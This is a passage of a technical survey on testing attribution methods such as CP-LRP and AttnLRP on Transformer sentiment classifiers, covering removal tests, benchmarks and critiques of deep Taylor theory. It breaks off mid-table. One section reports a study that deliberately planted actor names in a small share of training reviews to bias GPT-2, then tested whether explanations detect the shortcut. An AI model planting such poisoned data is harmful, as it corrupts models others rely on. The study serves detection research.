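CP-LRP and AttnLRP often give the same word different relevance scores, and checking conservation doesn't show which score is right. Most researchers therefore test the scores by changing the text. If "great" has high relevance for the positive class, removing it should lower the positive logit.

This test has two main versions. Leave-one-out scores test whether removing a word with twice the relevance has twice the effect on the output. Removal curves, which record the output as more and more words are removed, test only how the relevance scores rank the words.

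### What counts as removing a word?

In the two-token head, "great" had a value of 3, "dull" had a value of −1, and the output was 2.2. Removing either token leaves all the attention on the other, so the leave-one-out scores are 2.2 − (−1) = 3.2 for "great" and 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 for "dull".

The general formula follows from the softmax. When token $i$ disappears, the remaining weights must still add up to 1, so the softmax divides each of them by $1-p_i$. If $y$ is the original output and $y_{\setminus i}$ is the output without token $i$, then

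$$y-y_{\setminus i}=y-\frac{y-p_iv_i}{1-p_i}=\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,(v_i-y)$$

A token's leave-one-out score depends on how far its value is from the head's output, which is the weighted average of all the values. Suppose a head attends equally to two copies of "great", each with a value of 3. Removing one copy leaves the output at 3, so each copy has a leave-one-out score of zero, while CP-LRP gives each a relevance score of 1.5.

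None of the propagation rules described so far produces the scores 3.2 and −0.8. These add up to 2.4, more than the output of 2.2, so no rule that satisfies conservation could produce both.

The numbers also depend on how words are removed. Many researchers keep the token in the text but set its embedding to zero. In this head, that sets the token's match and value to zero, but the token still receives some attention. Huang and Chan (2026) distinguish two versions of this test in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The model can recompute its attention weights for the changed text, or the researcher can keep the original weights.

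| | great | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the token completely | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Effect of a zero embedding, attention recomputed | 2.61 | −0.02 |
| Effect of a zero embedding, attention fixed | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| CP-LRP relevance | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| AttnLRP relevance | 1.37 | −0.04 |

In this single head, CP-LRP exactly predicts the effect of removing a word when attention is held fixed. Huang and Chan think that fixing attention tests what each word contributed in its original context, and that recomputing it tests which words the model could use when its attention can change. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

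### Unnatural reviews

A classifier trained on complete reviews may behave erratically when half the words are missing, and researchers have tried several ways to limit this problem. Deleting a token shifts the position of all later tokens and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both effects by leaving the token in place and preventing the other tokens from attending to it. Ali and colleagues replaced removed words with an unknown-word token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a mask token is a good replacement in models that learned to fill in masked words, because they have learned to treat it as missing information. BERT learned this in its initial training, but generative models such as LLaMA did not. The same paper notes that generative models have also never learned to treat a zero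 embedding or a padding token as missing information.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the method of removing words affects the result. They illustrate their test with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50. Suppose an explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the researcher deletes all the other words, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve 79% of the difference from the empty text. If the researcher instead replaces the other words with words from other reviews, the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%.

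Basu and Chakraborty also compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of words. In the example, the highlighted words beat 92% of the random selections with deletion and 68% with replacement. The comparison matters because removing almost any words changes the output, so a large change alone doesn't show that an explanation found the right words.

The test covered seven language models and four datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB, and kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens each time. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether attention-based explanations beat more than 55% of random selections. Which method gave better results depended partly on text length. Deletion tended to give better results on short texts, while replacement usually did on IMDB's longer reviews. For Llama 3.2 on IMDB, attention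 beat 71% of random selections with deletion and 92% with replacement.

When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method did worse than random selection. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. On SST-2, gradient scores beat random selections more than half the time in only two of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty did not test LRP, so it is unknown how CP-LRP or AttnLRP would compare with the same random selections.

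Huang and Chan found a different bias in an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, so the prediction changes less. On IMDB, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Gradient×Input kept 19. Random scores therefore preserved the prediction better (0.132 versus 0.086), although they contain no information about the review.

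Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Random scores then came last at preserving predictions on SST-2 and IMDB with both language models they tested. But when they removed the high-scoring words instead, random scores still came first of nine methods at changing predictions on SST-2 with one model and second with the other. Most of the explanation methods in this comparison therefore failed to identify words whose removal mattered more than usual in short reviews, and LRP was not among them.

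### Leave-one-out scores on BERT

In October 2025, You et al. compared relevance scores from CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores on two BERT-base classifiers, one trained on SST-2 and one on IMDB. To get the leave-one-out scores, they hid one token at a time with the attention mask and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They correlated these scores with the relevance scores for each review, then averaged the correlations over each dataset.

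They also computed removal curves and, as in the AttnLRP tests, the gap between them, where larger is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

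CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, and both did far better than rollout and Integrated Gradients. Even so, CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 means relevance accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the effects of removing single words. On IMDB, the two LRP methods were almost equal and accounted for only 6% to 7%. You et al. suggest that the words in longer reviews may be more strongly correlated with one another. For example, removing one of five compliments from a long review may change little.

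The last row shows that leave-one-out is not an ideal standard either. When You and colleagues ranked tokens by their leave-one-out scores, the gap was smaller than for both LRP methods, particularly on IMDB. One likely reason is that leave-one-out undervalues redundant words. In the head with two copies of "great", it would rank both copies alongside irrelevant words, although removing both would remove all the evidence. On IMDB, You and colleagues also removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save computation, but calculated leave-one-out scores for single tokens. The effects of 16 separate removals don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing the block.

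On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the words that supported the prediction, and CP-LRP was better at finding those that didn't matter or counted against it. Removing the most relevant tokens first gave an average output of 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for CP-LRP (lower is better). Removing the least relevant first gave 0.88 for AttnLRP and 1.00 for CP-LRP (higher is better).

### Which layers make the difference?

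You and colleagues then combined the two methods. They started with AttnLRP and treated the attention weights as constants in only some of BERT's twelve layers. CP-LRP does this in all twelve.

| Layers with constant attention weights | Correlation, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
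| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the upper six layers accounted for all of the improvement in correlation. The tenth layer had the largest effect of any single layer, raising the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32 on its own. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers.

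The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Constant weights in the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation to 0.30, while constant weights in only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The gap, by contrast, improved mainly when the later layers had constant weights. On long reviews, the two measures therefore locate AttnLRP's errors in different parts of the network.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule. Making a layer's attention weights constant removes both AttnLRP's softmax rule and its equal split of relevance between weights and values, since all of the relevance then goes to the values. Either change could have improved the correlation.

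The small differences in the SST gap probably mean little. Making the weights constant in layers 1 to 12 instead of layers 2 to 12 lowered the gap from 0.98 to 0.79, but making them constant in only the first layer raised it from 0.83 to 0.87. Since changing one layer can move the gap by at least 0.04 in either direction, AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is weak evidence that it ranks words better.

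You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a small network without a softmax, and that hiding tokens can produce unnatural inputs. They compared only a few propagation rules and don't offer a better one, though they suggest treating a larger part of the attention calculation as a single step. In the small network, which classified handwritten digits, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the order of multiplication.

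### Why did AttnLRP do better in its own tests?

In the tests that introduced AttnLRP, it beat CP-LRP on IMDB by 2.50 to 1.72. Those tests also measured a gap between two removal curves, so the metric alone can't explain why CP-LRP did better on IMDB in the later study. But the metric does change the ranking on SST, where CP-LRP comes first by correlation and AttnLRP comes first by gap, using the same classifier and relevance scores.

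One likely reason is that the earlier tests used LLaMA 2-7b, where slightly more than half of AttnLRP's advantage on IMDB came from its rule for gated feed-forward blocks, which BERT lacks. The classifiers were also trained differently. The LLaMA model kept its original weights and only gained a linear layer, whereas You and colleagues used BERT models with weights adapted to film reviews.

The kind of removal may also matter. The AttnLRP tests set embeddings to zero, which in LLaMA's first layer produces a zero key, so the token's match with every query is also zero. AttnLRP's softmax rule measures the effect of a match relative to a match of zero, so it suits this test. You et al. instead hid tokens completely, so the remaining tokens shared all the attention. In the two-token head, AttnLRP's score of −0.04 for "dull" is close to the −0.02 effect of a zero embedding but far from the −0.8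 effect of complete removal. However, its score for "great" is too low in both cases, so the kind of removal explains at most part of the mismatch.

The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from their results which matters most. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a single model. Its method passes scores backwards much as AttnLRP does. By default, it applies AttnLRP's softmax rule and gives half of an attention head's share to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Researchers can change these proportions. If the values receive the whole share and the gates in the feed-forward blocks receive nothing, the method closely resembles CP-LRP.

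When the model had to complete factual statements, the token scores were most accurate if the values and their feed-forward counterparts received 50% to 70% of the total relevance. This suggests that giving queries, keys and gates a moderate share helps in LLaMA-type models, at least when the test uses zero embeddings. For scoring attention heads and neurons instead of tokens, the best share for the values was only about 20%.

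Jantsch and colleagues also tested sentiment classification on IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the probability of the correct answer after setting a review's highest-scoring tokens to zero, and again after keeping only those tokens. Their combined score is the difference between the two results.

| Method | Combined score, IMDB |
|---|---|
| Random order | 1.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.7 |
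| Rollout | 7.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.1 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 11.9 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 30.2 |

The new method's large lead indirectly supports AttnLRP's rules, since the two methods are so similar, but this comparison included neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP. The new method's developers also ran the comparison themselves, and their test used zero embeddings, which may suit the method for the same reason that they suit AttnLRP. Most of the other methods did much better on questions about short passages, where the answer depends on a few words, than on reviews, where many words express the sentiment.

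Outside text classification, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* found that LRP gave the most faithful scores in all three models it tested, two of which were language models adapted to biology. The researchers masked genes instead of words, so the result may not hold for film reviews.

### Tests with a known answer

Removal tests always change the text. Another approach is to leave the text intact and choose a task where grammar indicates the important word. Arras and colleagues built their 2025 verb-agreement benchmark from about 29,000 real sentences, using a parser to find each verb's subject. They explained the difference between the logit of the verb form the model predicted and that of the opposite form. The next table extends the earlier results to larger models and another method, ALTI-Logit, again showing how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring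 tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| Gradient×Input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| LRP, constant attention | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
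| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |

ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't pass relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. It was the best method on both GPT-2 models but clearly worse than AttnLRP on both Llama models. Testing only on GPT-2 would have led a user to choose the wrong method for Llama. On BERT base, the size of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP.

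The ranking also depends on how researchers measure success. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit beat LRP with constant attention by 13 percentage points in the table, but LRP gave the subject a larger share of all positive relevance, 37% compared with 34%. No method gave the subject more than 41% on any model.

A third measure counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had positive relevance, or outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. On every model, both LRP variants scored between 23% and 45% on this measure, compared with 50% for random relevance scores. Arras and colleagues attribute these results to the measure itself. They argue that relevance need not change sign at the edge of the subject, because other words in the sentence can also support the correct verb form.

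Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort results even more. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those answers and 0.81 with the correct subjects, where 1 means the subject always ranks first.

Even a perfect answer key for a subject-verb agreement benchmark identifies the word that *should* determine the verb, which may not be the word the model used. In "the dogs near the trees bark", a model could predict the plural verb partly because of "trees". A faithful explanation would then give "trees" a high score, and the benchmark would penalize the explanation. Sentiment is even harder to benchmark this way because no rule of grammar identifies the one word that makes a review positive.

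Researchers can get more reliable answers by planting the evidence themselves, for example by training a classifier on reviews in which an added word reveals the label. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used pairs of almost identical texts to test explanations of GPT-2 small on SST-2, scoring the model's internal features instead of words. The explanations located an added sentiment signal fairly well, with a score of 0.79 where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.52 when the difference was a deletion. Word scores may have a similar weakness, because a missing "not" can't receive relevance.

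The same paper found that attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects of changing the features. Rank correlations between methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Several heat maps of a review may therefore look alike because they share the same errors.

### Agreement with people

Human annotations are the easiest reference answers to obtain for sentiment, but agreement with them measures an explanation's plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether plausible explanations also tend to be faithful, using about 400 examples for each of three language models. People had marked the words in each example that determine how two sentences are related. The correlation between agreement with these markings and success in the removal test was below 0.04 in every model. The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but evidently we can't assume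 that a method reflects the model because it highlights the same words as people.

An implausible explanation doesn't necessarily reflect which words the model relied on, either. Basu and Chakraborty examined four cases in which gradients highlighted words such as "a" instead of adjectives like "gorgeous". In all four, the highlighted words did worse than every random selection, with both deletion and replacement.

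## Does the Taylor theory guarantee a correct explanation?

Removal tests and grammar benchmarks rank CP-LRP and AttnLRP differently depending on the model and the measure. A proof that one set of relevance scores is correct would resolve this disagreement. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) dispute a 2022 overview's claim that deep Taylor decomposition makes LRP "a trustworthy and robust explanation method", arguing that the theory does not support it. The theory can look like a proof of correctness because it builds on Taylor's theorem.

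### Where a root point may lie

A network of linear layers and rectifiers is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies in another region, the gradient there may be unrelated to the gradient at the input, and the error is unbounded.

The function $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$ has an output of 2 for an input of 3. Its output is zero at $x=0$, but the slope there is also zero, so an expansion around this point gives the input no relevance. The valid root is $x=1$, at the edge of the input's region, where the slope of 1 gives a relevance of $1\times(3-1)=2$. Montavon and colleagues restricted biases to zero or less, mainly to ensure that the origin would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf use a function like this one to show that the restriction does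 not make the origin a valid root.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding each layer separately does not allow more distant roots. A neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, so its root must stay where those layers behave linearly. The proof starts at the output, where the relevance is the logit itself, so the logit's linear region limits the root. Each step down to a lower layer keeps the earlier limits.

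The usual propagation rules include no check for this condition. Sixt and Landgraf therefore calculated the root points explicitly for a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten neurons per layer, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Under the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. The share of valid roots could be lower, since two separate regions can have the same gradient. At 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as at the input, so these roots cannot explain the output. The basic, z-plus and w² rules also produced invalid roots.

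The network was untrained, so these percentages do not carry over to a sentiment classifier. Sixt and Landgraf only wanted a counterexample, though they expect deeper networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

### What happens when the root point moves

Their other main argument concerns how the root changes when the input changes. For a layer with a single activation $a$, let $g$ be the slope and $\tilde a(a)$ the root that the explainer's rule selects. The relevance and its derivative are

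$$R(a)=g\,\bigl(a-\tilde a(a)\bigr),\qquad R'(a)=g\,\bigl(1-\tilde a'(a)\bigr)$$

The expansion one layer further down uses $R'(a)$. If the root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, $\tilde a'$ is zero and the layer passes down its ordinary slope. Over many layers, these slopes multiply to give the network's gradient. Apart from any relevance remaining at the root itself, the result is

$$R(x)=\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x)$$

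With a root at zero, this is Gradient×Input, although one motivation for the layer-by-layer method was to find something more stable than the gradient.

The explainer still has a lot of freedom in choosing the root, as the two roots of the additive classifier for "not a great film" showed. Any shares for "not", "great" and "film" that add up to the score of 0.9 can be produced by some root point. For example, "not" gets the full 0.9 if the root raises its input from 1 to 1.75 and leaves the other words unchanged. The score at that point is −1.2 × 1.75 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 0, and because the function is linear everywhere, the root lies in the right region. Yet this explanation attributes the entire positive score to "not", the only word that lowered it.

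A root that moves with the input gives the explainer even more control. Suppose $a=2$ and the root is at 1. A fixed root passes down the slope $g$. The rule $\tilde a(a)=a/2$ puts the root in the same place but passes down only $g/2$. If the root moves three times as fast as the input, it passes down $-2g$, which reverses the sign of the relevance below. All three rules give this layer the same relevance. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify virtually any explanation. Their definition does not require the relevance at each root to be exactly zero. Adding that condition would exclude some of these choices but, as the additive classifier shows, would still leave too many.

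The z-plus rule finds its roots by shrinking the actual activations, so the roots move with the input. In practice, researchers avoid the extra derivatives by treating the influence of the upper layers as a constant, which is justified only if the root stays in the same region as the input.

Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but then $g$ also changes with the input. Its derivative enters $R'(a)$, the next layer down requires a second derivative, and a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. GELU, softmax and layer normalisation are all smooth, so this problem arises throughout a Transformer, and the propagation rules for them omit the higher derivatives.

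### Rules that ignore later layers

The critique grew out of an earlier finding about image classifiers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. This changes the predictions, so it should also change the heat maps. With the z-plus rule, the maps stayed almost the same, except that their sign sometimes flipped. The rule also produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

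This happens because z-plus shares are never negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons. One passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the other passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second.

| Layers passed | Share of the first input if relevance starts at neuron 1 | Share if it starts at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% |

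After four layers, the heat map hardly depends on where the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. The upper layers can then change only the overall scale of the heat map, and software removes that difference when it rescales the map for display.

To measure the effect, they sent random relevance vectors down through two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With most of the modified rules they tested, the resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. This did not happen with the basic LRP rule, which equals Gradient×Input in such networks, because its negative shares prevent different starting vectors from converging.

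*When Explanations Lie* suggests that few researchers had noticed the fault because standard image datasets show one object per picture. A mixed review would reveal it more easily. CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the epsilon rule in a Transformer's linear layers and keep negative relevance, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem is more of a concern for Chefer and colleagues' first method, which leaves out negative contributions in layers with learned weights. The loss of information from later layers may be one reason that method needed gradients to distinguish between classes.

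*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these heat maps represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. If so, the maps could still be useful, but their values would not be shares of a logit.

### A disputed benchmark

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a benchmark from questions about pictures of simple objects, where researchers know which objects each question concerns. In the 2022 journal version, they reported that z-plus heat maps matched these objects closely. This seemed to contradict the earlier finding, and they suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

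Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% in the original work. They compared 1,000 heat maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind, and with maps for a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but changing the answer had no visible effect.

The network's design explains both results. It combines its representation of the question with every pair of locations in an 8 × 8 grid of image features. The question therefore affects the activations, which help determine how the z-plus rule divides relevance. This means a heat map can highlight the right object without any information from the final layers about why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere". Retraining only those layers to give different answers would not change the heat map.

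The benchmark result is still valid, since the maps locate the objects well. But it does not show that the maps explain the answer. Showing that requires checking whether the explanation changes when the answer does.

### Two expansions inside AttnLRP

AttnLRP expands the softmax at the actual matches and layer normalisation at zero. The choice of reference point for the softmax makes a clear difference in the two-token head, where "great" had an attention weight of 0.80.

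| Expansion of the weight on "great" | From the matches | Constant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Taylor expansion at the actual matches | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| AttnLRP's version at the actual matches | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Ordinary Taylor expansion at zero | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

An ordinary expansion at the input assigns no relevance to the matches, because the input does not differ from its own reference point. AttnLRP multiplies out the term $J(m-\tilde m)$, where $J$ is the slope, $m$ the match and $\tilde m$ its reference value. It assigns $Jm$ to the matches and moves $-J\tilde m$ into the constant. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this assignment equals Gradient×Input, and say they chose the Taylor notation to make the constant visible. Taylor's theorem is valid for all three rows of the table and does not establish which one should determine the relevance.

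Expanding normalisation at the input would leave almost everything in the constant, so they chose zero despite the poor approximation there. Their principle is that an operation should have a constant part only if it produces a nonzero output when all its inputs are zero. A softmax does this, but normalisation and multiplication do not. The principle is consistent and keeps the scores numerically stable, which are reasons to adopt it beyond conservation and benchmark scores. It is less convincing for the softmax, because the attention weights depend only on the differences between matches, so a match of zero has no special meaning.

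Achtibat and colleagues can also defend the theory as a tool for designing rules. They point out that many divisions satisfy conservation, and that a faithful one should approximate the original function as closely as possible. They can use a Taylor expansion to find candidate rules, then run experiments to see how well those rules work. Sixt and Landgraf's criticisms do not count against this use, but the support for a rule then comes from the experiments and extends only to the kinds of models and tests those experiments covered.

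The choice of rule can also depend on taste. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and others that advises asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices, such as the baseline or a modified backpropagation rule. A clear report on a Transformer would therefore state how the method treats the softmax, products and normalisation.

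Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), who include two developers of Deep Taylor decomposition, still write in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* that the theory mathematically justifies LRP. Their framework assigns relevance to every path through a network so that the values sum to 1. The relevance of any group of neurons is the sum over the paths that pass through it, which makes scores comparable between layers. The framework defines how to add up these values, but the values themselves still depend on the propagation rule.

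### One function, two explanations

An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same explanation for any two networks that always produce the same output. Before AttnLRP existed, a 2017 counterexample showed that LRP violates this property, using two equivalent networks that differed only in the arrangement of their rectifiers.

You et al. proved that AttnLRP's equal split also fails, because its shares depend on the order in which the network multiplies. In their example of 2 × 3 × 4, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12 in one order and 12, 6 and 6 in another. Gradient×Input passes this test, although it breaks conservation. It gives each factor 24 in either order because derivatives depend only on the function.

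In their test on two digit classifiers that differed only in this order, AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of 0.79. Leave-one-out scores agreed perfectly between the classifiers, as did Integrated Gradients scores. But Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, so an invariant method can still poorly predict the effect of removing part of an input.

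A larger propagation step might solve the problem. If AttnLRP treated 2 × 3 × 4 as one product of three factors, its rule would give each factor 8, regardless of their order. You et al. similarly suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single steps. Researchers already do this for image networks, merging a normalisation layer with the layer before it to make explanations more stable. However, the softmax makes standard attention harder to merge.

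### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

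$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model responds to changes in one input near its present value, such as whether a small increase would raise or lower the output. Consider two single-input models, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first is $f(x)=x$. The second rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 2 at $x=0.5$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Both models' outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1. Yet a small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

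The general proof constructs such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour. If a test based only on the scores must work for every model, then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity and sensitivity are the test's worst-case probabilities of correctly recognising each of the two behaviours. Random guessing already achieves equality. The theorem assumes that the inputs are continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the last condition.

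The theorem does not cover CP-LRP or AttnLRP as researchers apply them to Transformers. Neither method is complete, because biases absorb relevance and AttnLRP's softmax rule assigns some to a constant as well. The basic rule is complete with a baseline of zero if a network contains only rectifiers and linear layers without biases. But doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so these models are not rich enough for the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues also require an attribution method to depend only on the model's function, the baseline and the input. AttnLRP does not meet this requirement, because it can give two different scores for the same function and input.

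A method that falls outside the theorem can still be unreliable. The plain gradient also falls outside it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can correctly detect the effect of sufficiently small changes. In their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The experiments did not include text or LRP.

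They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. The test never raises a false alarm and detects a real response more than 90% of the time, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result. According to You and colleagues, no method that scores inputs one at a time, which would include LRP, can faithfully explain certain very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for groups of inputs can explain such functions faithfully. In a review, this could mean giving "not great" one score instead of dividing it between the two words.

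## What have relevance scores revealed about sentiment classifiers?

Ali and colleagues used CP-LRP to test whether people's names biased the predictions of a publicly available sentiment classifier, a version of DistilBERT trained on SST-2. Researchers often test this by inserting different names into a template sentence, but such sentences may not resemble the training data, which can make the predictions unstable. Ali and colleagues instead used real review sentences, applied CP-LRP to the difference between the positive and negative outputs, and collected the relevance of every name.

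Ali and colleagues found no consistent difference between the relevance scores of women's and men's names. The two groups' scores had similar distributions, although men's names were more common in the reviews. Among individual names, "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, and "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" most strongly towards negative. The highest-ranked woman's name was "sally jesse raphael", which they attribute to "raphael" being typically male, though they did not test that explanation.

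Ali and colleagues describe these results as biased responses to certain kinds of names. They argue that relevance is less misleading than a count of how often a name appears in positive predictions, because it separates the name's contribution from that of the surrounding words. However, this separation is incomplete in a Transformer, because a name's relevance also depends on the rest of the sentence. The score for "chan" comes from sentences about people called Chan, which differ from the sentences used to score "coen". One non-Western family name near the negative end is also too little evidence of a pattern.

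A more direct test would replace "chan" with "lee" in the same sentences and measure how the output changes. If the classifier favours Western names, the output should rise across many sentences and name pairs, and by more than when one Western name replaces another. Some of the new sentences would be odd, but most of each text would still be a real review.

### Swapping actors' names

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran a test of this kind on a classifier they had deliberately biased. They replaced some of the actors' names in IMDB training reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on short extracts from the reviews. For testing, they prepared about 10,000 extracts in three versions, changing only the actor's name and keeping the actor's gender the same.

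The next table shows the accuracy when 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name.

| True sentiment | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Inserting the name associated with the opposite sentiment lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. Because only the name changed, these results show directly that the name affected the prediction, which the DistilBERT study could not show.

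Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether word scores could distinguish the planted names from random ones. They compared Integrated Gradients, LIME and their own new method, but not LRP. Their method selects the attention heads that most affect the choice between the two labels, then multiplies each token's attention weight by the effect of its value on that choice. Their method and LIME separated the names better than Integrated Gradients did. Switching off the selected heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, so those heads carried much of the bias.

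### Do word scores survive retraining?

The DistilBERT results come from a single trained model, and another model trained on the same reviews might respond to names differently. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, measured how much word scores change with retraining. They trained BERT classifiers on four datasets: film reviews from the Stanford treebank with five sentiment classes, tweets, IMDB reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. They then retrained each classifier from a different random initialisation and correlated the word scores of the two versions.

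| Method | Treebank | Tweets | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights traced through the layers | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

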